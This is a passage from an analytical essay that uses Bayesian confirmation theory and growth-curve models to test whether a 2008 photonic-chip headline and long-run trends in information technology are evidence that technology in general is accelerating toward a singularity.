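Brodsky notes that the largest content companies run private networks, which grow faster than the public Internet, and store copies of popular material near its users. Both practices reduce the need for public international links, so the table may exaggerate the slowdown. TeleGeography also estimates total demand for international bandwidth, at more than 6.4 Pbit/s in 2024, well above the figures for the public Internet. Growth in total demand slowed too, from 45% in 2020 to 29% in 2024, according to *International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps* (Mauldin, 2025).

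AI could reverse the trend, but it had had little effect on international traffic by September 2026. Operators of public backbone networks told TeleGeography that AI had not yet caused a surge. Brodsky cites a study by the company AppLogic in which AI traffic on fixed networks grew by 90% in 2025 but remained negligible compared with video and social media. TeleGeography's *Connecting the AI Revolution* forecasts that international bandwidth use, including for AI, will grow by an average of 24% a year from 2025 to 2035. At that rate, it would double about every three years and grow 64-fold in about 19 years.

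## When an observation supports a hypothesis

Even if the Sydney chip had made the whole Internet 60 times faster, that would be evidence of general acceleration only if such gains are more likely when technology as a whole is accelerating than when it is not. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely they are. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how much this comparison should change our confidence in general acceleration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that the rule connects what hypotheses imply about the evidence with how strongly the evidence supports them.

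### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Someone who gives general acceleration a probability of 10% gives it odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

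odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The numbers in the examples below are made up for illustration. Suppose the press reports a record-breaking chip in a given year with probability 0.99 if there is general acceleration and 0.97 if there is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. A report therefore raises the odds of general acceleration from 0.111 to 0.113, and its probability from 10% to 10.2%.

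Now suppose researchers choose 200 technologies in advance and check ten years later whether growth rates have risen in most of them. Measurement is difficult, so they might find this with probability 0.6 if there is general acceleration and 0.1 if there is not. The likelihood ratio is 6, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 6:9 and the probability from 10% to 40%. If there is general acceleration, the chip report is more probable (0.99) than a positive result in this test (0.6). But the positive result is much stronger evidence because it would be unlikely without general acceleration.

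The rule does not supply the starting probability. A person who started at 50% would move to 50.5% after the chip report and to 86% after the test. People who disagree about the starting probability can still agree on the likelihood ratios, and therefore on which of two observations is better evidence.

A surprising event is not necessarily strong evidence. The statistician I. J. Good, who also proposed the ultraintelligent machine, points out in his survey *Weight of Evidence* that the probability of the exact evidence in a criminal trial is usually minute, often below 1 in 10^100, whether the accused is guilty or innocent. Only the ratio between those two probabilities matters. He also cites a 1942 argument by the statistician Joseph Berkson that an improbable result counts against a hypothesis only if some alternative would make it more probable. A 60-fold gain therefore supports general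 acceleration only to the extent that general acceleration would make such a gain less surprising.

Good defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply, so their weights add, and evidence against the hypothesis has negative weight. Alan Turing used the idea in 1941 to break wartime codes. His unit was the ban, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 10. Good considered a tenth of a ban, the deciban, to be about the smallest weight that human judgement can perceive. A deciban corresponds to a ratio of roughly 5/4. The imaginary test provides 7.8 decibans, and the chip report less than 0.1.

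### "Consistent with", "supports" and "demonstrates"

An observation is consistent with a hypothesis if it could happen when the hypothesis is true. This is a very weak relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) credits David Hume with observing that many rival hypotheses usually remain compatible with everything we know. It illustrates this with an invented colour from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "blite" if it is black and examined before a certain date, say in 2061, or white and first examined later. Every black raven seen so far fits "all ravens are blite" as well as it fits "all ravens are black", although the two hypotheses imply different colours for ravens first examined after that date. Similarly, the Sydney chip is consistent with general acceleration, with steady growth and with growth that will soon stop.

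An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, a definition of evidence that the computer scientist Allen Downey proposes in *Absence of Evidence*. By this definition, the chip report in the example supports general acceleration, because its probability is 0.99 if that hypothesis is true and 0.97 if it is false. People who call the chip evidence for the singularity may therefore be right, but the evidence is so weak that it should hardly change anyone's mind.

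Demonstrating a hypothesis requires much more than supporting it. The observation has to be so improbable under every serious alternative that little doubt remains. Raising a probability from 10% to 99% takes a likelihood ratio of 891, or about 29.5 decibans. Even that does not prove a hypothesis that covers an unlimited number of cases. Carl Hempel's *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)* (1945) observes that no finite amount of evidence can conclusively verify a law such as gravitation, though it can confirm one.

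The word "confirm" can mean that evidence has raised a hypothesis's probability or that the probability is now high, so it is easy to mistake support for demonstration. Fitelson and Hawthorne, in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*, note that even Rudolf Carnap, a founder of the field, had both meanings in mind in different parts of the same book, as he later acknowledged. Popular Science wrote that the chip had "demonstrated" the theory of the singularity, but the chip made the theory at most very slightly more probable.

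### Counting headlines

A defender might answer that the chip was one of many such advances. If 100 reports each have a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.97, and we treat them as independent, their combined ratio is about 7.7. This would raise the probability of general acceleration from 10% to 46%. With 400 reports, the probability would exceed 99%.

The error is treating the reports as independent. Good states that weights of evidence can simply be added only if the observations are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The reports meet this condition only if someone who already knew whether technology was accelerating could learn nothing from one report about whether to expect another. In practice, one report is often a good reason to expect more.

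The Sydney announcement shows how a single event becomes many headlines. domain-b and the technology site Slashdot both covered it on 10 July 2008, Slashdot in a post by the user Da Massive, *Photonic Switching to Boost Internet Speeds* (2008). HITB followed the next day with *Optical networking heralds superfast internet* (2008), and TechPowerUp published *Scientist Develop 60x Faster Internet Scratch Switches* (2008) on 16 July. Popular Science took the story from The Tech Herald, and Engadget's *Photonic breakthrough could mean 60x faster internet speeds*, by Murph, credits The Future of Things. In February 2009 the team announced that the chip could also monitor network traffic, and both New Atlas (2009) and Electronics Online's *Terabit comms moves closer* (2009) repeated the claim of a 60-fold gain.

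Together, the eight reports provide about as much evidence as one, raising the probability from 10% to 10.2%. Once the university had announced the chip, other outlets were about equally likely to copy the story whether or not technology as a whole was accelerating, so each repetition has a likelihood ratio of about 1. If we counted the reports as independent, they would raise the probability to 11.6%.

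Reports of different results can also share a cause. Science in Public's *Light-powered chip smashing records* reports that a later photonic chip from the same Sydney centre could make the Internet 1,000 times faster. The centre's claims of 60, 100 and 1,000 times do not establish an accelerating trend, because all three were one group's predictions about what its devices could achieve, and they did not all use the same network for comparison.

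Governments fund photonics laboratories every year, universities publicize their results, and technology sites look for records to report. Suppose that the world either has a research industry of this kind, which produces a record every year, or has none, and that the example's 0.99 and 0.97 are the probabilities that it has one with and without general acceleration. After the first report, all the others would then be certain under either hypothesis, so 100 years of reports would have the same likelihood ratio as one. Real cases are less extreme. If 100 reports came from five independent developments, they would raise the probability from 10% to 11%, compared with 46% if all the reports were independent.

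The selection of news weakens the evidence further. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each try to break a record every year, and each succeeds with probability 1% if there is general acceleration and 0.5% if there is not. Someone who chose one laboratory in advance and saw it succeed would have evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. A newspaper reader who learns that some laboratory has broken a record knows only that at least one of the 1,000 succeeded. The probability of that is 99.996% with general acceleration and 99.3% without it, a ratio of about 1.007.

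A complete count would recover much of the lost information. If exactly ten of the 1,000 laboratories succeeded, the likelihood ratio would be about 7 in favour of general acceleration, enough to raise a probability of 10% to 44%. If exactly five succeeded, the ratio would be nearly 5 against, and the same 10% would fall to about 2%. The newspaper headline could be the same in both cases. Murph began his Engadget item by saying that news of a laboratory "breakthrough" that will revolutionize the web arrives "every so often". If such news arrives regularly whether or not technology as a whole is accelerating, one more example is very weak evidence.

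The economist John Maynard Keynes used "weight" in another sense, which may explain why a large number of headlines feels persuasive. In the discussion printed with Good's survey, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld points out that Keynes's weight always grows as evidence accumulates, because it measures the total evidence for and against a hypothesis, whereas probability reflects the difference between the two. A hundred headlines could therefore have great weight in Keynes's sense but almost none in Good's.

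### Evidence that could have gone the other way

If an observation would raise our confidence in a hypothesis, failing to make that observation must lower it. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes the rule of probability behind this, which mathematicians also call the law of total expectation. The probability we assign to the hypothesis now must equal the average of the probabilities we might assign after looking, weighted by how likely we are to arrive at each one.

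The two earlier examples both start from 10% and obey this rule:

| Observation | Chance of the observation | Probability of general acceleration afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A record-breaking chip reported | 97.2% | 10.2% |
| No record-breaking chip reported | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| The 200-technology test passed | 15% | 40% |
| The 200-technology test failed | 85% | 4.7% |

A report is very likely and would raise the probability by about 0.2 percentage points, while a year without one is unlikely but would lower it by 6.4 points. When we weight each change by its chance, the gain and the loss are equal. The same is true of the test, where a pass is unlikely but would raise the probability a lot, and a failure is likely but would lower it modestly.

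Someone who became more confident in the singularity because of the chip should therefore have been ready to become less confident if no such chip had appeared. Probably few people were. Nobody writes articles citing a month without a faster Internet as evidence against the singularity. Yet the lack of an expected observation can be good evidence. Downey gives the example of unicorns. People have explored most of the world's land, so if unicorns existed, somebody would probably have found one by now.

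In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee, who had heard the confessions of condemned witches, described what happens when investigators ignore this rule. If the accused had led a bad life, the court took it as proof of guilt. If she had led a good life, the court took that as proof too, reasoning that witches try to appear virtuous. Fear and calmness in prison both counted against her. Since every possible observation led to the same verdict, none of them was evidence of guilt.

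The accelerating-change version of the singularity hypothesis, in which new methods replace exhausted ones, can be misused in a similar way. A supporter could count every new record as a sign of continued acceleration and every slowdown as a sign that the next method is about to arrive. Neither could then raise the probability of the hypothesis. For records to count as evidence, the supporter would have to say in advance how long a slowdown must last to count against the hypothesis. Anyone who takes the 2008 chip as a small point in favour should also take the slowing growth of international bandwidth since then as a point against.

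Good reports a related result that Turing discovered, that the expected likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis is 1. In the chip example, suppose there is no general acceleration. Then 97% of years will have a report, with a ratio of about 1.02, and 3% will have none, with a ratio of 1/3. The average is exactly 1, and a single year without a report cancels the effect of about 54 years with one. Someone who counts both kinds of year therefore has no reason to expect a false hypothesis to look better over time. But someone who counts only the reports multiplies the odds by 1.02 each time, and so approaches certainty whether or not the hypothesis is true.

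### Black ravens and white shoes

The argument from faster internet also depends on the idea that each instance of a generalization supports it, which the philosopher Jean Nicod stated in the 1920s. On this view, a black raven supports the hypothesis that all ravens are black, and a technology that accelerates supports the hypothesis that all technologies accelerate.

Hempel showed that the idea has a strange consequence. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", and a red pencil is an instance of the second statement. If evidence for a statement is also evidence for any equivalent statement, then a red pencil supports the hypothesis that all ravens are black. Hempel accepted this conclusion and argued that it seems absurd only because we judge the evidence using other knowledge, such as that the pencil is not a raven.

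Observing a non-black object that is not a raven can support the hypothesis that all ravens are black, but only very slightly. The psychologist Fred Leavitt (1997), in *Resolving Hempel's Raven Paradox*, considers a case with two ravens and 98 birds that are not black. An investigator could prove that all ravens are black by checking both ravens or by checking all 98 non-black birds. Finding that one raven is black therefore provides half of the necessary evidence, while finding that one non-black bird is not a raven provides only 1/98 of it.

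An instance of a generalization can even count against it. In *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, Good (1967) supposes that we live in one of two worlds. The first contains 100 black crows, no crows of any other colour and a million other birds. The second contains 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random, and it is a black crow. The chance of this was about 1 in 10,000 in the first world and 1 in 1,000 in the second, so the likelihood ratio is about 10 to 1 against the hypothesis that all crows are black. If we had thought the two worlds equally likely, the black crow would lower the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to about 9%.

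Good also divides the weight of evidence into two parts. Learning that the bird is a crow gives a ratio of about 10 against the hypothesis, because crows are much more common in the world that has a white one. Learning that this crow is black gives a ratio of 1.001 in favour, because every crow is black in the first world and 1,000 out of 1,001 are black in the second. If we had decided beforehand to find a crow and then looked at its colour, only the second part would have counted. So a black crow can be evidence for or against the hypothesis, depending on how we selected it.

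Likewise, a spectacular gain in one technology does not automatically favour general acceleration, even slightly, because the alternatives might produce such gains more often. Suppose there are 1,000 technologies. In a world with general acceleration, growth rates rise modestly in nearly all of them, and ten improve 60-fold in a decade. In another world, talent and money flow into a few fashionable fields, so 30 technologies improve 60-fold in a decade while most of the others slow down. If we pick a technology at random and find that it has improved 60-fold, the likelihood ratio is 3 against general acceleration. This example is hypothetical, and nothing shows that these two worlds are the real alternatives.

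Hempel replied to Good the same year in *The White Shoe* (1967). He argued that the evidence against the hypothesis came from the detailed information about the two worlds, not from the black crow, which he thought undeniably supports the hypothesis by itself. Fitelson and Hawthorne conclude that Good refuted the claim that an instance supports a generalization whatever else we know, but not Hempel's narrower claim that it does so when we know nothing else. In 1968 Good tried to refute that claim too, by imagining a newborn baby with infinite intelligence. The baby would at first think that ravens probably do not exist, in which case "all ravens are black" is true because there are no exceptions. Finding a black raven would therefore make the statement less probable. Fitelson and Hawthorne found this argument completely unconvincing.

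Hempel's narrower claim does little to support the argument from faster internet, because readers in 2008, unlike the baby, could have known that networks had been improving since the telegraph and that laboratories regularly announced records. The chip's value as evidence about technology in general depended on that knowledge.

Downey's treatment of the ravens shows how much such assumptions matter. Downey first treats every possible combination of numbers of black and non-black ravens as equally likely. Drawing a black raven at random from all things then raises the probability that all ravens are black from 10% to 20%, a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Under Good's assumptions, the same kind of observation is evidence against the same kind of hypothesis.

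Hempel also concluded in his reply that descriptions of objects, not the objects themselves, confirm or disconfirm hypotheses. For example, a black crow might have an albino sister. Described as "a black crow", it confirms that all crows are black, but described as "a crow with a white sister", it refutes this. Likewise, the chip sounds like an instance of acceleration when described as "a chip that makes the Internet 60 times faster", but not when described as "a chip that runs at half the rate of an experiment from 2000", and only the second description is accurate.

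### What the argument gets right

A steady run of technical gains is good evidence against stagnation. If most technologies had stopped improving, a decade in which many of them repeatedly broke records would be very surprising. "No general acceleration" covers both stagnation and steady growth, so evidence against stagnation can raise the probability of general acceleration indirectly. Suppose that stagnation, steady growth and general acceleration are the only possibilities, and that we observe such a decade:

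| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of such a decade under the hypothesis | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 30% | 0.05 | 2.3% |
| Steady growth | 60% | 0.90 | 83.1% |
| General acceleration | 10% | 0.95 | 14.6% |

The probability of general acceleration has risen by almost half, a much larger effect than that of the single chip report. But steady growth has gained far more probability, and general acceleration is still less than a fifth as likely. Because the probability of stagnation is now close to zero, a second decade of the same kind would raise general acceleration only to 15.6%. Repeated gains can therefore give someone who believes technology has stalled good reason to change their mind, but they give little reason to someone who already expects it to improve at a constant rate.

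The defender is also right that many weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Turing's codebreakers relied on this when they recorded small weights of evidence on sheets of paper printed in the town of Banbury, which gave the ban its name. Good explains the principle with a die that may be loaded to show a six one third of the time instead of one sixth. Each six has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of loading, and each other throw has a ratio of 4/5. No single throw is strong evidence, but if a loaded die shows a typical 33 sixes in 100 throws, the combined ratio is about 2,800 in favour of loading.

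The method works only if we count every throw. A fair die would typically show about 17 sixes in 100 throws, and the full record would give a ratio of about 840 to 1 against loading. If we were told only about the sixes and multiplied their ratios, we would get about 131,000 to 1 in favour of loading for the same die. A collection of technological breakthroughs is like the list of sixes because it leaves out the fields in which progress was ordinary or slow.

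With a complete record, slight evidence from many sources could be decisive. If independent evidence from 100 technologies had a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each, it would raise the probability of general acceleration from 10% to 99.9%. This would require technologies that do not all depend on the same cause, such as cheaper computing, and that someone chose before knowing how they had performed. A record speed is unlikely to have a ratio as high as 1.1, because steady growth also produces new records.

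## Constant growth, accelerating growth and growth that levels off

Steady and accelerating growth have differently shaped curves, but the difference shows only over many years. Some of the curves that forecasters fit to technology reach a singularity at a definite date, and others never reach one.

### Exponential growth has no special date

A quantity *y* that grows exponentially follows the formula

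y = y₀ · e^(gt)

where y₀ is the starting level, *t* is the time in years, *g* is the growth rate and *e* is about 2.718. The doubling time is ln 2 / *g*.

An exponential curve has the same shape over any two periods of equal length. If a network's speed doubles every two years, it rises 1,024-fold from 1980 to 2000 and again from 2000 to 2020. A chart of the second period looks like a chart of the first, except that the numbers on the vertical axis are 1,024 times larger. Both charts look flat on the left and steep on the right, so people in either 2000 or 2020 could conclude that the take-off had just begun. The curve also stays finite at every date.

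Anyone who expects exponential growth to end in a singularity therefore needs a further premise, such as a threshold with special consequences. Kurzweil's appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) estimates that a functional simulation of the human brain takes 10^16 calculations per second, and that $1,000 would buy this much computing around 2023. That date depends on the choice of threshold, because the pattern of growth does not change in that year. Kurzweil also gives a figure of about 10^19 for simulating every neuron and connection in detail. This threshold is a thousand times higher and would take ten more years to reach at one doubling a year, his estimate of the pace in 2005. He would also have to show that crossing the threshold changes the course of progress, which does not follow if software is the main bottleneck, as Chalmers believes.

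The other possible premise is that the growth rate itself rises.

### Curves with a rising growth rate

Kurzweil derives his double exponential in two steps. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to *W*, and *W* increases at a speed proportional to computing power, so dW/dt = cW for some constant *c*. The solution is an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil then adds the resources that people spend on computing, which he assumes grow exponentially on their own:

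dW/dt = c · e^(bt) · W

The growth rate is now c · e^(bt), which rises exponentially. If it doubles every 20 years, a rate of 2.5% in 2005 becomes 5% in 2025 and 10% in 2045. *W* soon becomes enormous but remains finite at every date.

A finite-time singularity, a date at which the curve goes to infinity, arises if the growth rate depends on the level that the quantity has already reached. The simplest equation of this kind is

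dy/dt = k · y^(1+a), with a > 0

Dividing both sides by *y* shows that the growth rate is k · y^a, so it rises whenever *y* does. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) teaches the solution with human population as the example:

1. Put everything that contains *y* on one side: y^−(1+a) dy = k dt.
2. Integrate both sides from the starting level y₀ at time zero: y₀^−a − y^−a = a · k · t.
3. Solve for *y*: y = (y₀^−a − a · k · t)^(−1/a).

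The expression in brackets shrinks by the same amount every year and reaches zero at time *T* = 1 / (*a* · *k* · *y*₀^*a*). At that moment the formula divides by zero and *y* becomes infinite. The term *k* · *y*₀^*a* is the initial growth rate. If that rate is 2.5% a year, the singularity is 40 years away when *a* is 1 and 400 years away when *a* is 0.1. If *a* is 0, the equation describes exponential growth and there is no singularity.

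When *a* is 1, the curve is a hyperbola, y = C / (T − t). If the limit *T* is 2045 and the level is 1 in 2005, *C* is 40. The level reaches 2 in 2025, 4 in 2035 and 8 in 2040. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the 40 years. The growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left, so it rises from 2.5% in 2005 to 5% in 2025 and 20% in 2040. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) points out that a hyperbola's growth rate increases steadily over the whole range, with no unusual burst at any time, although the curve seems to explode suddenly.

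A small change in assumptions can turn a double exponential into a curve with a singularity. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) shows that *y* follows a double exponential if its growth rate is 1 + ln y, but reaches a singularity in finite time if the rate is 1 + (ln y)². Sandberg also questions why the resources for computing grow on a fixed schedule in Kurzweil's derivation. If better technology made the economy grow faster, and the economy paid for more computing, the same equations would produce a singularity. Kurzweil knew this but rejected such equations because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because he thought the trends so far matched a double exponential. Sandberg replies that a model can describe present growth accurately even if it breaks down later.

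### Growth toward a ceiling

The logistic curve is S-shaped. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, it is one of the two S-shaped curves that technology forecasters use most. Its equation is

dy/dt = r · y · (1 − y/K)

where *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the growth rate far below it. The solution is y = K / (1 + (K/y₀ − 1) · e^(−rt)). The growth rate at any moment is r · (1 − y/K). At one ten-thousandth of the ceiling, it is 99.99% of *r*, and at one hundredth it is still 99% of *r*. In between, the technology has improved 100-fold while its growth rate has fallen by about 1%, far too little to notice in real data. By the time the growth rate has halved, the technology is at half its ceiling and has less than one doubling left.

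Early data therefore provide almost no evidence about where the ceiling is, or whether one exists. Sandberg notes that knowledge might follow a logistic curve if there are only a finite number of useful facts about nature. The "singularity" would then be the curve's midpoint, where absolute progress is fastest and begins to slow.

The following table compares the four curves. Each starts at a level of 1 in 2005 with a growth rate of 2.5%. The double exponential's growth rate doubles every 20 years, the hyperbola approaches infinity as the date nears 2045, and the logistic curve levels off at 4.

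| Curve | 2010 | 2015 | 2025 | 2035 | 2044 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Exponential | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Double exponential | 1.15 | 1.35 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| Hyperbola | 1.14 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 40 |

After five years, the highest and lowest values differ by less than 2%, and after ten years by about 6%. A measurement error of a few percent would hide most of the difference. The curves separate clearly only over several doublings, so testing for acceleration requires data over a long period.

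### Six long series in information technology

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) is the most careful test of this kind. It uses a database, published by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee in 2006, that covers information storage, transmission and calculation. Each task has one measure of performance and one of performance relative to cost, which makes six series, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. The storage series run from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks, the transmission series from single cables to coaxial and optical cables, and the calculation series from mechanical calculators to supercomputers.

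The team kept only the data points that set a record, meaning that no earlier device had done better. The historical data have many gaps, and with this rule the team did not have to track every device on the market.

Koh and Magee had assumed that each measure grew at a constant rate, and had fitted a straight line to its logarithm. When Nagy and colleagues examined the errors left over from these fits, they found that two assumptions behind the method were wrong. The trends were not straight, and the errors were not independent. They replaced the straight line with a more flexible formula:

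y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

The constants α and β set the position and steepness of the curve, and the shape parameter λ determines whether growth accelerates. As λ approaches 0, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. Growth is slower than exponential if λ is positive and faster if λ is negative. When λ is negative, the formula solves dy/dt = k · y^(1+a), where *a* = −λ, and the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero at the singularity. With a λ of −0.1, for example, the doubling time would fall by about 0.07 years each year, or seven years in a century.

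The team also allowed errors close together in time to be correlated, with the correlation fading exponentially as the gap grows. A device that is ahead of the trend is often followed by others that are ahead for the same reason, so treating their errors as independent would exaggerate the evidence, as counting several reports of one chip does.

In all six series, λ was below zero and the difference was statistically significant. This is evidence that growth accelerated over the period as a whole rather than staying at a constant exponential rate.

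This is the strongest case that information technology has accelerated in the relative sense. Unlike a headline about one fast chip, the test could have counted against acceleration, if λ had been zero or higher. The researchers who chose the measures had expected a constant rate. But the six results are not independent. They cover only three tasks, each measured by performance and by performance relative to cost, and advances in electronics affected more than one task.

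### Choosing between curves that fit equally well

If the exponential is rejected, several faster curves remain possible. Nagy and colleagues compared the power function above with Kurzweil's double exponential and with a two-piece exponential, whose growth rate changes once and is otherwise constant. The three curves stay close together within the historical period, but their projections diverge enormously over the following decades.

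A curve with more adjustable parameters can almost always fit the same points better, so the team used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalizes each extra parameter:

BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(number of data points) − 2 × (log likelihood)

The likelihood is the probability of the data under the fitted curve. Lower scores are better, and in a series of 20 points, an extra parameter lowers the score only if it makes the data at least 4.5 times as probable. The simple exponential had four parameters, including those that describe the errors, while the power function and the double exponential had five each and the two-piece exponential had six.

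The two-piece exponential scored better than the power function in every series except bandwidth. The double exponential scored worse than the power function in four of the six. The team considered all these differences much too small to rank the functions. In a separate test, however, the two-piece exponential fit significantly better than the simple exponential in all six series.

The choice matters for the singularity hypothesis because growth rates keep rising toward a singularity under the power function, whereas under the two-piece exponential they rose once and may never rise again. The history of computing offers some support for a single rise. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) found that performance relative to cost improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, or about 2% a year. Improvement accelerated sharply around the war and then averaged 55%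 a year until 2001. *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth* (Denning and Lewis, 2017) describes growth in the speed of the fastest computers since 1940 as exponential.

Other authors divide the same history differently. The computer scientist Jim Gray's *What Next?* identifies three growth curves, the first with a doubling every seven years from 1890 to 1960. Kurzweil says computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. Nordhaus's tenfold gain in a century implies one doubling every 30 years before the war. All three found slower growth in the early period, but they differ widely on how much slower, and the curvature of a long series depends heavily on its earliest points. Nagy and colleagues quote a warning from the investor Steve Jurvetson that people can tell almost any story by choosing the segments. They therefore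 estimated the breakpoints from the data and declined to interpret them as technological revolutions.

A curve may forecast progress well without showing what causes it. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, with Wright's law, in which it falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of total production. The two performed almost equally well because production tends to grow exponentially, and when it does, both laws predict the same costs. If production stopped, Wright's law would predict no further progress, while Moore's law would predict progress at the usual rate.

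### The curve's singularity and the technological one

Because λ is negative in all six series, each fitted power function goes to infinity at some date. Nagy and colleagues distinguish this mathematical singularity from the technological singularity of Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. They also found the margins of error much too large to date the singularities meaningfully.

In *The singularity as a phase transition* (2011), three of the four researchers, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, argue that the quantity should not be expected to become infinite on such a date. In their view, the trend cannot continue past that date, so a different pattern of growth must replace it beforehand. They criticize Kurzweil and Yudkowsky for dismissing finite-time singularities on the grounds that infinite progress is impossible, and they consider such scenarios plausible enough to take seriously.

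Growth can fall below a fitted hyperbola decades before the curve's singularity, as human population did. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years, and the curve went to infinity on 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), it was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, but population began to fall behind it around 1993. Sandberg dates the divergence to the 1970s. The main cause was falling birth rates.

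Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Population followed a hyperbola for about two and a half centuries from about 1700. The curve had a singularity in 2030, but Yakovenko now predicts that population will peak in that year. The singularity correctly implied that the pattern could not last, but what followed was slower growth. The singularity hypothesis predicts that progress will become even faster. Even if a hyperbola fits computing speeds, their growth could slow in the same way as population growth.

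### Limits of the 2011 result

Each of the six series joins several technologies end to end. Even if each technology follows a logistic curve, the combined curve can have almost any shape, depending on when successors arrive and how much better they are. *Big and Small* (2010) describes particle accelerators, whose energy rose by a factor of 10^10 in 60 years. Each type of accelerator improved exponentially up to a ceiling, and the overall curve was exponential too. By contrast, Sandberg reports that François Meyer and Jacques Vallee concluded in the 1970s that many technologies had grown faster than exponentially, probably along hyperbolas made up of smaller logistic curves. Joining technologies does not by itself create acceleration, and the combined curve continues only if another successor arrives, which a fit to past data cannot guarantee.

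Using only record values is a reasonable way to follow the best available technology, but it makes stagnation hard to see because every point is higher than the one before it. If the last record in a series dates from 2000 and nothing better appears for five years, those five years add no points, and the fitted curve stays as steep as it was.

The model may also be wrong about how errors behave. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied the costs of 53 technologies and found that forecasts work better if each year's surprise permanently shifts the technology's path. In the 2011 model, errors fade with time. If surprises accumulate in the six series too, a long run of chance surprises could make constant growth look curved, and the test would reject constant growth too easily. The 2011 model estimates from the data how slowly errors fade, which reduces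 this problem but may not remove it.

Nagy and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that they tested their curves on the same data they had fitted. They call such fits unreliable and warn that the curves may not predict future performance. They also expect physical limits to stop hyperbolic growth before the singularity, and mention that costs could stop it sooner, as the price of a chip factory was doubling every three years.

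### Later tests

A better test is to fit a curve to the earlier part of the data and check its forecast against the later part. Nagy and colleagues did this with cost forecasts for many technologies in 2013, as did Farmer and Lafond two years later, but neither study tested the faster-than-exponential curves of 2011. Farmer and Lafond's method extends the average past rate of change from the latest known cost. It worked well without any acceleration, but most of their series were short, often with only 15 or 20 points. They cite the 2011 result as a sign that constant growth may be a good approximation only over about 50 years or less. Growth can therefore look constant over two decades and still accelerate over a century.

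Newer figures for information technology do not show the shrinking doubling times that a continuing hyperbola requires. Rieber and a co-author, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, extended several series, partly with Koh and Magee's data:

- Calculations per second per dollar continued to grow exponentially.
- Hard-drive storage per dollar had grown exponentially for about 30 years. In October 2011 floods in Thailand destroyed factories, prices rose for a time, and afterwards they stayed fairly flat.
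- The capacity of DRAM chips, a computer's main memory, doubled about every 18 months for 20 years, every two years from 1998 and only once between 2006 and 2010.
- Processor clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Kurzweil's 2005 book had used an industry forecast to extend the exponential to 2016, and actual speeds fell well short.

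DRAM and clock speed were not among the six measures of 2011, but calculations per dollar and disk storage were.

Purchasing data from particle physics show what laboratories actually bought, so they avoid the bias of counting only record-setting performance. *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013) tracks how much processing power, disk storage and long-distance network capacity $1 million bought for several experiments over three decades. A constant doubling time of 1.3 years fits the processor data well and the disk data fairly well, though the data are also consistent with a marked slowdown from about 2010. Network capacity per dollar jumped sharply once, when European governments ended their telephone monopolies. Someone fitting a curve to those prices could mistake the effect of a legal change for an acceleration in technology.

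None of these sources refits the six curves of 2011, so they do not show which one was right. Together with the slower growth of fibre capacity after 2000, they make it more likely that the growth rate rose during the twentieth century and then stayed constant or fell than that it is still rising. The 2011 result remains good evidence that information technology accelerated in the past, but the later data give little reason to extrapolate that acceleration to a singularity.

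## From one technology to technology in general

Information technology is only part of technology, so even clear acceleration there would leave open whether technology in general is accelerating. The argument from faster internet to general acceleration has four steps:

1. Internet technology is improving very fast.
2. Internet technology is typical, so other technologies are improving in the same way.
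3. Gains in internet technology carry over, so other technologies improve faster because of it.
4. Technology in general is therefore accelerating.

Faster networks could support the conclusion about technology in general in two ways. If networks are typical, their progress is evidence of how other technologies are progressing. If their gains carry over, they cause progress elsewhere, even if nothing else improves as fast. In both cases, network progress must also be accelerating, not just fast. A typical technology that improves by 40% every year would be evidence that other technologies also improve at a steady rate.

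### Kurzweil's case for all of technology

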